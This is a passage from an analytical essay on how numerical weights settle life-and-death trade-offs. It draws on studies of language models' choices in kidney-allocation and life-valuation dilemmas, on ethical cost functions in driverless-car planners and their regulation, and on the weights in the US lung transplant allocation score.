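Software might learn its weights from a language model instead of a survey, or a hospital might ask a language model for advice. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put the questions from these human studies to nine models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. All nine are now old, and later models may behave differently.

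The models' choices matched people's in the clear cases. In the contested pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' research, most models often chose the patient whom most people had rejected. The models' choices depended more on years of life gained and hours of work, while people gave more weight to waiting time and obesity.

The models' answers were also far more uniform than people's. In 14 simpler questions about age, drinking and dependants, 17% of human answers went against the majority choice for that question. The equivalent figure for the models, each asked 60 times, ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

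Some of this consistency came from relying on a single feature. In a separate test with 28 pairs of patients, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. People also usually put age first, but sometimes passed over a younger patient who drank heavily and had had cancer. In the vehicle case, setting w to 1 or 0 is equivalent to a single-feature rule.

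When Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin toss, the models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people did. Replacing the coin toss with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" changed the results somewhat for a few models, but indecision remained rare.

The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and tested them on other choices by the same people. The best of the four, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 58% to 77% accuracy when people had to choose, and from 45% to 66% when they could toss a coin instead. A simple decision tree trained on the same data did about as well, at 78% and 64%.

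Fine-tuning also taught the models to toss coins, but usually not in the cases where people did. The models missed more than 75% of the cases in which a person had tossed a coin, and more than 60% of their own coin tosses were in cases where the person had made a choice. Some of these errors may be unavoidable. If people's choices change from day to day, their decisions to toss a coin probably do too, and no model could predict those perfectly.

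### Exchange rates between lives

A language model's choices may imply a weight that its answers never state. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models which of two states of the world they preferred and restricted the answer to "A" or "B". They repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and fitted a statistical model similar to Bradley-Terry, in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average.

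To compare lives from different countries, they varied the number of people and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of lives from a country, and a and b are constants for that country. An exchange rate is the number of lives from one country that has the same utility as one life from another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life.

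Because of the logarithm, a small error in the utilities can produce a large error in these exchange rates. If a is 0.5, a gap of 1.15 in utility gives a rate of 10 to 1, while a gap of 1.0 gives 7.4 to 1. The question was also ambiguous, because it didn't specify what would happen to the people in the option that the model rejected.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) questions whether the rates reflect a stable preference. In its experiment, GPT-4o compared lives from the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, its ratings again favoured some countries over others. It chose "no preference" for every pair of countries when a five-point scale included that option.

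This is strong evidence against saying that GPT-4o "believes" an American life is worth a tenth of a Japanese one. But the forced choices still matter for software that has to pick a path or a patient. The people who preferred a coin toss also leaned one way when they had to choose. If designers used GPT-4o's forced choices to set weights, the weights would be biased, even though GPT-4o expresses no preference when given that option.

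Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed similar across seven languages, different phrasings and deliberate typing errors. The order of the options mattered more when a choice was close. GPT-4o always picked whichever option was labelled "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. The researchers treat this dependence on order as a sign of indifference, and averaging the results from both orders gives an even split.

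Indifference is only one possible explanation for GPT-4o picking "A" in both orders. If $3,000 and the car were exactly equal, then by the small improvement test GPT-4o should choose the money at $3,100. If it still picked "A" in both orders at $3,100 and $3,500, it would be either treating the comparison as open across a range of amounts or ignoring small differences. The published example changes the amount too much to distinguish these explanations.

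### Newer language models

Several 2026 papers test newer models, though on moral dilemmas in general rather than exchange rates between lives. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave 50 clinical-ethics dilemmas to 12 models in January, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In July the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each question ten times. Its answers were almost perfectly consistent in 46 of the 50 cases, compared with 40 for GPT-5.2.

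The priorities behind the answers had shifted, however. Benefiting the patient remained the dominant value, with about two-thirds of the weight in both versions, but the weight on the patient's autonomy rose from 0.06 to 0.12 and the weight on justice fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Although each version was very consistent by itself, a hospital that relied on the model for advice could find that the priorities behind that advice had changed after an update.

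A model's choices also depend on the options it is given. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed alternative to dilemmas that had offered only two options. GPT-5's choices then served one type of value 8.4 percentage points more often and another 7.1 points less often. The largest shifts for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about the same size. Weights inferred from two-way choices may therefore be wrong for a planner that compares dozens of paths.

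*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) finds that the values a model appears to have also depend on how researchers connect to it and on the language of the question. Its tests included GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus and Haiku models. The results were not simply random, because some comparisons between models stayed the same across languages, such as the order of Opus and Haiku on the paper's measure. But a designer can't set a number for w from the order of the models alone.

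### How to tell noise from indeterminacy

Counting how often people choose each option is not enough. Suppose one person has a fixed weight of 0.75 and makes random errors, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Another is like the expert described earlier, who is equally likely to use any weight from 0.6 to 0.9 each time. If the first person's errors are of the right size, the two will look almost the same:

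| Risk on path A | Fixed weight with random errors: chooses A | Weight drawn from a range: chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.19 | 71% | 71% |
| 0.18 | 85% | 92% |
| 0.17 | 93% | 100% |

Reliably telling 85% from 92% would require one person to answer the same question about 200 times. Anyone would lose interest before then, and their answers would soon reflect boredom instead of judgment.

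Looking at how a person's answers fit together would be more efficient. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, distinguish noise in the response, where a person misapplies a fixed view, from noise in the preference, where the view itself varies. They used simulations to study how well software learns under each. The same distinction suggests an experiment with four parts:

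1. Ask about A and B twice in each session, over several weeks. Learning would show up as differences between sessions, with few changes of answer within a session.
2. In the same session, ask about A+ and B, where A+ is path A at a risk of 0.19. No single weight allows someone to choose B over A+ and A over B. With independent random errors, the person in the table would give this combination in about 15% of sessions. Someone who used one weight throughout each session would never give it.
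3. Let people answer that the paths are equally good, that neither is better but they are not equal, or that they don't know. Anyone who says "equally good" about A and B should then say that A+ is better than B.
4. Show people their conflicting answers and ask whether any of them was a mistake.

The last part is probably the most informative. People who made random errors should want to correct some of their answers, and people who learned something should reject their earlier ones. People for whom the comparison is indeterminate should be willing to stand by both answers, and should still not find A+ better than B. The researchers would also need to include trivial differences, like the one extra drink, to identify people who toss coins out of fairness.

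Existing studies cover parts of this design. Boerstler and colleagues repeated their cases but did not make small improvements to them, and McElfresh and colleagues offered a coin toss without asking what people meant by choosing it. The full experiment could not rule out a correct weight that nobody has found, because people might give the same answers whether or not one exists. But it could show whether asking more questions would narrow the range, which a public body would need to know before settling on a single number.

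## Automated vehicles: choosing a trajectory in an emergency

If a public body settled on a weight, engineers would have to build it into a *planner*, the part of a driverless vehicle's software that decides where the vehicle goes next. Many times a second, a typical planner adds up weighted penalties for each candidate trajectory and selects the one with the lowest total. To include safety in that total, it estimates how likely the vehicle is to hit each nearby road user and how much harm a collision would do.

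The simplest designs have no special procedure for emergencies. Every candidate trajectory in an emergency has a high penalty, and the vehicle takes the one with the lowest, as it would when changing lanes.

### Weights that don't look moral

According to Wang, the cost function usually includes terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy efficiency. Only safety sounds like a moral consideration, but the software weighs it against the others.

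Suppose a car can pass a cyclist with one metre of clearance or two. The closer pass has a 2 in a million risk of seriously injuring the cyclist. The wider pass halves the risk but needs a sharper swerve, which passengers dislike. If the weight on risk is 1,000, the costs might be:

| Clearance | Risk cost | Comfort cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One metre | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Two metres | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

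The car takes the closer pass. Over ten million such passes, a fleet would injure about 20 cyclists instead of 10. The planner would select the wider pass only if the weight on risk were above 2,000, so with the comfort term included, it trades the cyclist's safety for comfort at a fixed rate, even if nobody intended it to.

Engineers can't avoid this by giving safety absolute priority, because any movement carries some risk and the vehicle would never set off. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Wang notes that much of the engineering research on planners looks for ranges of weights that work reliably across driving conditions. Those are the weights that make a car drive well, whereas the experts' range of 0.6 to 0.9 covers the weights they consider defensible.

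### A planner with explicit ethical terms

Geisslinger and colleagues have published the most fully worked design that states its ethical weights openly. It is research software, which they tested in simulation. It defines risk as

R = p × H

where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where each road user will go and how uncertain the prediction is, and the planner calculates p from that. H is the estimated probability that the collision would cause a serious injury, from a formula fitted to American crash records. The main input is the change in a road user's speed on impact:

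Δv_A = [m_B / (m_A + m_B)] × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The formula therefore predicts much more harm to the pedestrian, and separate coefficients for people not enclosed in a vehicle increase the difference.

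The harm model does not use age or gender. It also does not rank death against lifelong disability, because Geisslinger and colleagues did not want to decide in general which is worse. Each road user's risk for a trajectory is the highest value of p × H at any moment along it.

The planner sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity and considers only the highest level that has any trajectories in it. One that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk falls to a lower level. The car therefore stays behind a cyclist if overtaking is too risky, however much time it would save. Below that limit, comfort and progress still compete with risk. If no trajectory is fully valid, the planner drops comfort and progress and minimises the risk cost alone:

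J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The four terms represent four principles:

- J_B is total risk, divided by the number of road users.
- J_E is inequality, the average difference in risk between any two road users.
- J_M stands for the worst-off. It is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, whatever its probability, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- J_R is a discount for responsibility. Each person has a score from 0 to just under 1 for how far they are responsible for the danger, and the planner counts less of their risk if the score is high.

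People can be responsible because they broke a traffic rule, because they are driving something heavy and fast, or because they had room to avoid the collision. The planner assesses rule-breaking and room to avoid the collision using *reachable sets*, the areas a road user could physically and legally get to. A pedestrian who appears outside the area they could lawfully have reached may bear some responsibility. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

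### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues compared this planner with two others in 2,000 simulated scenarios. A "selfish" planner minimised only the vehicle's own risk, and a "standard" one ignored risk. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and researchers had designed others to be dangerous.

Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison was based on the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner left the vehicle with about the same risk as the selfish planner, but the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, was much lower. This is encouraging because it suggests that a car can protect people outside it without adding much risk for its passengers.

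But those figures are the planner's own estimates of risk, which it was built to reduce. The harm in the simulated crashes is a better test, and by that measure the advantage over the selfish planner largely disappeared for pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The experiment also could not test the responsibility principle, because the other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and never reacted to the vehicle.

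The ethical planner weighted the principles equally in every run, so the results don't show how other weights would change them. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the choice of weights to a future social consensus.

### How easily the answer changes

To apply the formula to paths A and B, take 0.20 and 0.08 as values of R, and assume that nobody is responsible for the danger and that a collision would be equally severe on either path. The average risk is 0.05 on path A and 0.06 on path B, and the average difference between two people is 0.10 on A and 0.04 on B. With equal weights, B has the lower cost. A has the lower cost only if the weight on total risk is more than six times the weight on inequality.

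This result assumes that the planner counts only the four people in danger. If it also detects people standing safely on the pavement, the costs change:

| People detected | Cost of A | Cost of B | Path selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.100 | B |
| 9 | 0.067 | 0.067 | Tie |
| 10 | 0.060 | 0.061 | A |

Including six bystanders who face no risk on either path is enough to reverse the decision, which seems hard to justify to the lone pedestrian. Averaging the total risk doesn't prevent this, because the inequality term still depends on how many safe people it includes.

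The exponent γ can also decide the case, though it looks like a technical detail. Suppose a collision is more likely but less severe on path A (p = 0.4, H = 0.5) than on path B (p = 0.1, H = 0.8). The risks are still 0.20 and 0.08. With four people and equal weights, the planner selects A if γ is 13 or less and B if it is 14 or more. Leben's maximin rule, which takes probability into account, would select B whatever the value of γ.

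The responsibility term has a more worrying flaw. As printed, it isn't divided by the number of road users, although the total risk term is. With four people, increasing the risk to anyone with a responsibility score above 0.25 would therefore *lower* the sum of these two terms. If the lone pedestrian had stepped out illegally and had a score of 0.5, the cost of A would fall from 0.15 to 0.05, and the car would take path A. Dividing by four gives 0.125, and the car takes path B. Geisslinger and colleagues clearly intended the second version, since they say the planner should never try to increase a responsible person's risk without benefit. The mistake is easy to correct but would be hard to notice from the list of principles.

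*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, a 2026 successor, objects that planners calculate risk only from the vehicle's point of view, even when they count the risk to others. A planner has the car's intended path, but an oncoming cyclist has to guess it, and may swerve in response to a manoeuvre that the planner rates as safe. The paper's planner can estimate risk from each road user's perspective. These estimates generally differed, and the vehicle drove more cautiously when other people would have found its plans hard to predict, which seems a real improvement.

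### Ranking claims instead of adding risks

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes a design called the Ethical Valence Theory. Each road user has a *claim* on the vehicle not to be harmed, which is stronger if the injury would be worse. Each also has a *valence*, a ranking that reflects how much priority society gives to that type of person. The design combines the two using a rule called a *moral profile*, and doesn't add up risks to different people.

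The vehicle normally uses a planner with three duties: not to endanger its passengers, not to endanger anyone else, and to obey traffic law. If every available action would break at least one of these duties, the software treats the situation as a dilemma and switches to the ethical module.

Evans and colleagues describe two profiles, the "risk-averse altruist" and the "threshold egoist". The altruist protects the person with the highest valence unless the passenger would face a severe risk. The egoist protects the passenger unless someone with a higher valence would face a severe risk. They consider a severe injury reasonably likely once the change in speed reaches 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian, or 7.78 for someone in a car that crashes head-on.

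Suppose a car must hit either a pedestrian, who has the higher valence, or a wall. If the pedestrian's speed would change by 6 metres per second and the passenger's by 7, neither risk is severe, so the altruist hits the wall and the egoist hits the pedestrian. At 8 and 9 metres per second, both risks are severe, and the profiles, read literally, make the altruist hit the pedestrian and the egoist hit the wall. A full specification would need a further rule for such cases, which may matter most.

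Paths A and B endanger only pedestrians, who would all have the same valence if it depended on the type of road user. If a claim reflects the size of the risk, the lone pedestrian has the strongest claim, and the vehicle takes path B. If it reflects only how bad the injury would be, all four claims are equal, and the theory can't choose by the number of people at risk because it forbids adding claims together. The theory avoids one weight, but it needs a ranking of people, a threshold for severe harm and a choice of profile. Evans and colleagues present this flexibility as an advantage because they want a tool that can implement different moral positions rather than a single correct one.

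### The motorcyclist's helmet

Evans and colleagues also discuss a case from the engineer Noah Goodall in which a driverless car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet would probably do less harm, but a rule requiring this would penalise people for protecting themselves and might discourage others from wearing helmets. Hitting the rider without a helmet would look like a punishment for breaking the law.

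Evans and colleagues suggest that designers might leave helmets out of the decision, but this would lead to more serious injuries. If the chance of a serious injury were 0.3 with a helmet and 0.5 without, a car that always minimised harm would cause 30 serious injuries in a hundred such crashes, while one that ignored helmets and chose at random would cause 40. The worry that minimising harm would discourage helmet use seems fairly weak, because a car will so rarely have to choose between two motorcyclists that few riders would stop wearing helmets. A better reason to ignore helmets is that it is unfair to hit a rider because they took care.

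A fact can improve a prediction of harm without being a fair basis for choosing whom to endanger. Geisslinger and colleagues' harm model has no input for helmets, but it uses mass and speed. A driver who bought a heavier car for safety could therefore make much the same complaint as the helmeted rider.

### Recognising everyone's interests

Tobey Scharding's *Recognize Everyone's Interests* (2021) deals with cases where every option kills someone. Scharding argues that killing the smaller group because of numbers alone disrespects the people in it, and defends an algorithm that will probably kill fewer people but doesn't decide by numbers alone.

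A lottery that favours the larger group would fit this description. If each of the four pedestrians had one ticket for the path that spared them, the vehicle would take path A three times in four. The lone pedestrian's risk would be 0.15 and each of the others' 0.02. If people instead had tickets in proportion to the risk they faced, the vehicle would take A about 55% of the time, and the risks would be 0.109 for the lone pedestrian and 0.036 for each of the others. Everyone would face the same risk if the vehicle took A two times in seven.

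All three could count as recognising everyone's interests equally, because they distribute different things: chances of winning, chances in proportion to need, and risk. A lottery may be more respectful than a sum, but its designer still has to choose what to equalise.

### Are these cases worth worrying about?

Many engineers and philosophers think discussions of driverless cars focus far too much on dilemmas. The runaway tram problem and the Moral Machine survey both replace a planner's uncertain risks with known victims. Dilemmas also seem to be rare, and most of the safety benefit comes from avoiding them. The UK Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites Waymo research that found 92% fewer crashes injuring pedestrians over 56.7 million driverless miles than with human drivers.

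When driverless cars kill people, the cause may have nothing to do with weights. No value of w would have saved Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by an Uber test car in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the car's software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path.

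The reply is that these critics are right about dilemmas but wrong to conclude that the weights don't matter. Wang cites the argument that the real ethical question in automated driving is how to distribute risk continuously across ordinary journeys. A car that passes a cyclist at one metre instead of two faces no dilemma and will almost certainly hurt nobody on any given day, but over ten million passes, ten more people are injured because of its weights. A European Commission expert group, which Geisslinger and colleagues follow, treats dilemmas as the extreme end of this everyday management of risk.

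The two designs reflect this disagreement. Evans and colleagues' software applies its ethical rules only once every option is bad, while Geisslinger and colleagues' software applies them all the time. The second approach seems better. By the time every action breaks a duty, the vehicle may have missed its chance to slow down, and whether it slowed down earlier depended on weights that were never checked by the ethical module. Switching the rules on only in a dilemma also requires the software to recognise dilemmas reliably, which is difficult when it can establish only that a collision is fairly likely.

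The critics are still right about perception, since a company with a limited budget would almost certainly save more lives by improving its detection of pedestrians than by refining w. But it has to choose some value for w either way, and thinking about that value takes little of that budget.

### What regulators require

Rules outside Germany give more detail on what software must ignore than on how it should choose. Under the European Commission's technical requirements, fully automated vehicles must use emergency braking or evasive steering to avoid foreseeable collisions and minimise risks to everyone. If some risk to human life is unavoidable, the software must not weigh personal characteristics. It must not put the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of its occupants, which appears to rule out the threshold egoist. A European Commission (2026) amendment changed how authorities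 assess vehicles and added rules for parking systems, but approval still depends on these requirements.

The Commission also says that software should take road users' vulnerability into account. This could conflict with the ban on using personal characteristics, because an 80-year-old is more vulnerable than a 30-year-old. Software can satisfy both rules by distinguishing pedestrians from drivers but not one pedestrian from another. The rules then allow either path A or path B, though the instruction to minimise risks may slightly favour A.

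UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft technical regulation, which says that when the driving system can't avoid a collision, it "shall aim to mitigate its severity." This requirement sets no numerical standard and doesn't explain how to compare a severe risk to one person with smaller risks to three.

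The forum also approved a companion regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. According to the United Nations (2026), it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of notification, and the Department for Transport expects it to take effect in early 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes both texts as relying more on companies' safety management, their documented case for safety and later monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, asked for comments on the draft technical regulation, partly to work out how it might affect future American rules.

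Great Britain is writing its own standard under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. In June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft *statement of safety principles*, which the government will use to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. It requires vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver. Three of its ten principles bear on emergencies:

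- Principle 3 asks vehicles to detect hazards and take timely action to avoid or minimise harm.
- Principle 6 asks them to minimise risk to occupants and other road users, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.
- Principle 7 asks them to interact safely with everyone, particularly the people most at risk in a collision.

Principle 6 comes closest to a rule about fairness, but it protects *groups*, such as cyclists. All four people in the running example are pedestrians, so the principle doesn't determine whether one of them may bear a much larger risk than the others. Someone could perhaps argue that people who walk alone are a group, but the draft doesn't include this argument.

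The department rejected a numerical target for safety, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British fleets are too small to show whether they had met one, local crash records vary in quality, and the results would arrive only after the government had authorised the vehicles. These objections to a target for overall safety are reasonable, but they don't apply to publishing the weights in a planner, because a company knows those weights before the first journey. The department also considered a principle on explainability but concluded that other parts of the framework would deal with it better.

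Responses to the draft have asked for different changes. The industry body techUK, in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, supports the safety standard and the decision to avoid numerical targets, but wants more guidance on applying the principles. Clinch and Chamberlayne of the law firm Stewarts, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, want stronger wording because they think being "considerate around" vulnerable people sounds weaker than the standard the government intends. The final statement needs Parliament's approval.

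These rules make it hard to find out what vehicles on the road actually do. The European Commission requires them to record when an emergency manoeuvre began and ended, where it happened and which software version was running. An investigator could use these records to establish that a car had swerved, but not which paths the planner had rejected or how it had scored them. The crash statistics that the Department for Transport cites show how often Waymo's vehicles were in collisions, but not how its software would choose between two groups of pedestrians. There is good evidence that planners in general use weighted costs, but the planners with explicit ethical principles are academic prototypes.

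### When measurement error exceeds the gap

The planner can use a weight to choose between two paths only if it measures their risks accurately enough. In the running example, path B's weighted risk is 0.024 lower than path A's when w is 0.6 and 0.024 higher when w is 0.9. A 12% error in path A's estimated risk is also 0.024, so it could cancel out the difference in either case.

Suppose the planner's estimates for the two paths contain independent random errors of a typical size (one standard deviation):

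| Typical error | Chooses A when w is 0.6 | Chooses A when w is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 18% | 79% |
| 20% | 33% | 66% |
| 50% | 43% | 56% |

With errors of 20%, about a third of the time the planner selects the path that is worse under its own weight. The critics are right that in a single crash the error may matter more than the weight. But random errors only weaken the weight's effect. In a hundred such emergencies, changing w from 0.6 to 0.9 doubles the number in which the lone pedestrian bears the risk, from 33 to 66.

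Errors that affect both paths equally don't change which path has the lower cost. Systematic errors on one path are worse than random ones. If a sensor bias made the software consistently underestimate the lone pedestrian's risk by 15%, it would treat 0.20 as 0.17 and choose path A at every weight from 0.6 to 0.9.

No one knows how often this happens on real roads. Evans and colleagues accept that estimates of harm will remain approximate, since a planner can't detect a passenger's posture or the strength of another car's frame. Errors in these estimates are most likely to change the decision when the costs of the paths are close, which is also when the weights matter. Companies could count these close cases by recording the costs of the two best paths at both ends of a weight range. Measuring the errors would be much harder, because telling a risk of 0.20 from one of 0.176 would take roughly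 2,000 comparable emergencies.

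## Scores that rank patients for organs and intensive care

Health services also turn patients' competing claims to life-saving treatment into a single number, and some publish how they calculate it. In the United States, everyone waiting for a donated lung has a composite allocation score between 0 and 100. When a donor's lungs become available, a computer ranks the medically suitable patients by score, and the patient at the top gets the first offer. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), made up of transplant hospitals, organ recovery organisations and others, sets the rules.

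### What goes into the lung score

HRSA's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* comes from the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the network. It gives the formula:

score = Σⱼ Wⱼ Rⱼ

Wⱼ is the weight on attribute j, and Rⱼ is the patient's rating on that attribute, from 0 to 1. Each weight is therefore the most points a patient can get for its attribute. The current weights took effect on 7 May 2026.

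| Attribute | Weight before | Weight now |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 |
| Has donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Distance from the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

Urgency and survival after a transplant have equal weights, but that doesn't make a day before a transplant worth the same as a day after it. Let d be the number of days a patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant, and s the number of days in the five years after one. Then:

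- urgency rating = (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24
- post-transplant rating = s / 1,826

For a patient with almost no time left, losing one more day adds about 0.22 points to the score, as much as 17 extra days of survival after a transplant. For a patient who can expect to live nearly the whole year, losing a day adds less than 0.01 points. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), the briefing that proposed the score, explains that someone who can wait only four days loses a quarter of their remaining access to organs each day, while someone who can wait 100 days loses 1%.

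HRSA's guide uses three invented patients as examples. Without a transplant, the 16-year-old can expect to live for 347 days of the next year, and the 69-year-old for 200.

| Points for | Patient aged 16 | Patient aged 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.17 | 3.23 |
| Survival after a transplant | 21.34 | 16.42 |
| Blood type | 4.72 | 2.11 |
| Antibodies | 4.72 | 0.45 |
| Height | 4.67 | 0.86 |
| Under 18 when listed | 18.89 | 0 |
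| Has donated an organ | 0 | 4.72 |
| Distance | 13.14 | 12.89 |
| **Total** | **67.64** | **40.69** |

The older patient has less time but scores 27 points lower. Even if that patient were about to die and so had the maximum of 23.61 points for urgency, the total would rise only to 61.07. The teenager would still lead without the points for age, mainly because of the points for antibodies, height and blood type, which rule out most donors. There is a good reason for these points, since another suitable lung might not come for a long time. But anyone who thinks a patient with hours to live should always come first has to reject these weights.

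A patient who joins the list the day before turning 18 gets 18.89 points for age, and one who joins on their 18th birthday gets none. That gap is as large as the difference in urgency points between a patient expected to live through the next year and one expected to live only 24 days.

### How the network chose the weights

The old rules sorted patients into groups, mostly by distance. As Miller and Alcorn point out, a very ill patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could rank below a healthier one at 249. Analysts found that giving distance 81% of the weight and medical priority only 10% best reproduced the old rankings for adult donors' lungs.

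The network then asked people to compare pairs of attributes, and 196 responded. They ranked children, survival before and after a transplant, and biological barriers to finding a donor near the top, and gave distance a weight of about 10%. The network had recruited them through its website, professional societies and patient groups, so their answers can't be treated as public opinion. Its lung committee followed many of their preferences but not all. Respondents favoured a weight of about 12% for people who had donated an organ, but the committee chose 5%, partly because past donors very rarely need a lung transplant.

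Simulations showed what different weights might do. These results give equal weight to survival before and after a transplant:

| Weight on distance | Deaths on the waiting list | Median distance (nautical miles) | Organs likely to need a flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 435 | 195 | 81.3% |
| 10% | 260 | 353 | 79.0% |
| 15% | 269 | 283 | 73.1% |
| 20% | 280 | 236 | 69.4% |

All three weights produced far fewer deaths on the waiting list than the old rules, so the case for changing the rules was strong. Choosing between the three is harder, because each increase in the weight reduces travel but adds about ten deaths. The committee chose 10%. It also considered giving urgency twice the weight of survival after a transplant, which cut deaths on the waiting list from 260 to 231. It preferred equal weights because its modelling suggested that they gave the best combined survival before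 and after transplants. Some people objected that survival after a transplant should count for less because it is harder to predict.

Researchers at MIT helped the committee by plotting how much changing one weight would worsen results on other goals. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues had already done similar work on livers. According to Wang, they used American registry data to simulate hundreds of policies across seven ways of distributing livers. For each policy they recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distances, and how transplants were spread across levels of illness. Their curves show which policies are dominated. They left the choice among the remaining policies to transplant policymakers.

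Once those people have chosen a policy, every liver has a definite first candidate, so a surgeon using the list never faces an unresolved comparison. The unresolved comparison is between policies, which seems better because people can then argue about deaths and distances instead of an abstract weight. Someone still has to decide how many miles of travel are worth one more death, so agreement isn't guaranteed.

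### What has happened since 2023

The score came into use on 9 March 2023, according to HRSA's *Second Round of Simulated Modeling Results for Continuous Distribution*. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (Krynychka and Hartwig, 2026) reports that early studies found higher transplant rates and lower waiting-list mortality. The simulations had predicted fewer deaths on the waiting list, but they had also predicted that the transplant rate would fall from 1.77 to about 1.6 transplants per patient-year, because patients who could safely wait would wait longer.

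Transplant rates unexpectedly fell for patients with blood type O, who can accept lungs only from type O donors. Neeraj Sinha, in a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, attributes this to the loss of a rule that had favoured patients with exactly the donor's blood type, a change whose effect the simulations had underestimated. The network corrected the points for blood type in September 2023.

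Another problem is that people don't always follow the list. In 2024, organ recovery organisations skipped patients in 19% of deceased-donor transplants across all organs, about six times as often as a few years earlier, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. For lungs, OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) reports that skipping rose at about the time the score came in. The score may have contributed by putting patients from many distant hospitals near the top of the list, which makes offers harder to arrange. But skipping also rose for organs that don't use this kind of score, so the score can't be the whole explanation.

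In November 2025 the network's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on distance from 10 to 15 and cut the other weights in proportion. It also replaced the scale that converts miles into points, which matters more than the new weight. Under the old formulas, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor scored about 1.25 points lower than an otherwise identical patient 400 nautical miles away. The new weight alone would have increased that difference to about 1.9 points. With the new scale, the difference is 9 points.

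Two patients differ only in urgency and distance from the donor. One is 400 miles away and can expect to live 200 days without a transplant. The other is 1,000 miles away and can expect to live 100 days. Under the old formulas, the more distant patient ranked first, and would have done so even with an expected 172 days to live. That patient now ranks second, and would rank first only if expected to live about 70 days or less.

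Many transplant specialists oppose the change. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT, 2026) says there isn't enough evidence to justify either the policy or the way the board adopted it. In comments on OPTN's proposal, two directors of a lung programme in Tampa argue that the change will hurt older patients with scarred lungs, who may need organs from further away. Other commenters say that the lung committee unanimously opposed it and that skipping had already declined. OPTN expects the change to shorten journeys and improve compliance, but accepts that it won't end skipping. HRSA (2026) invited comments until 3 July, and the emergency measure expires after 12 months unless the board adopts a permanent version.

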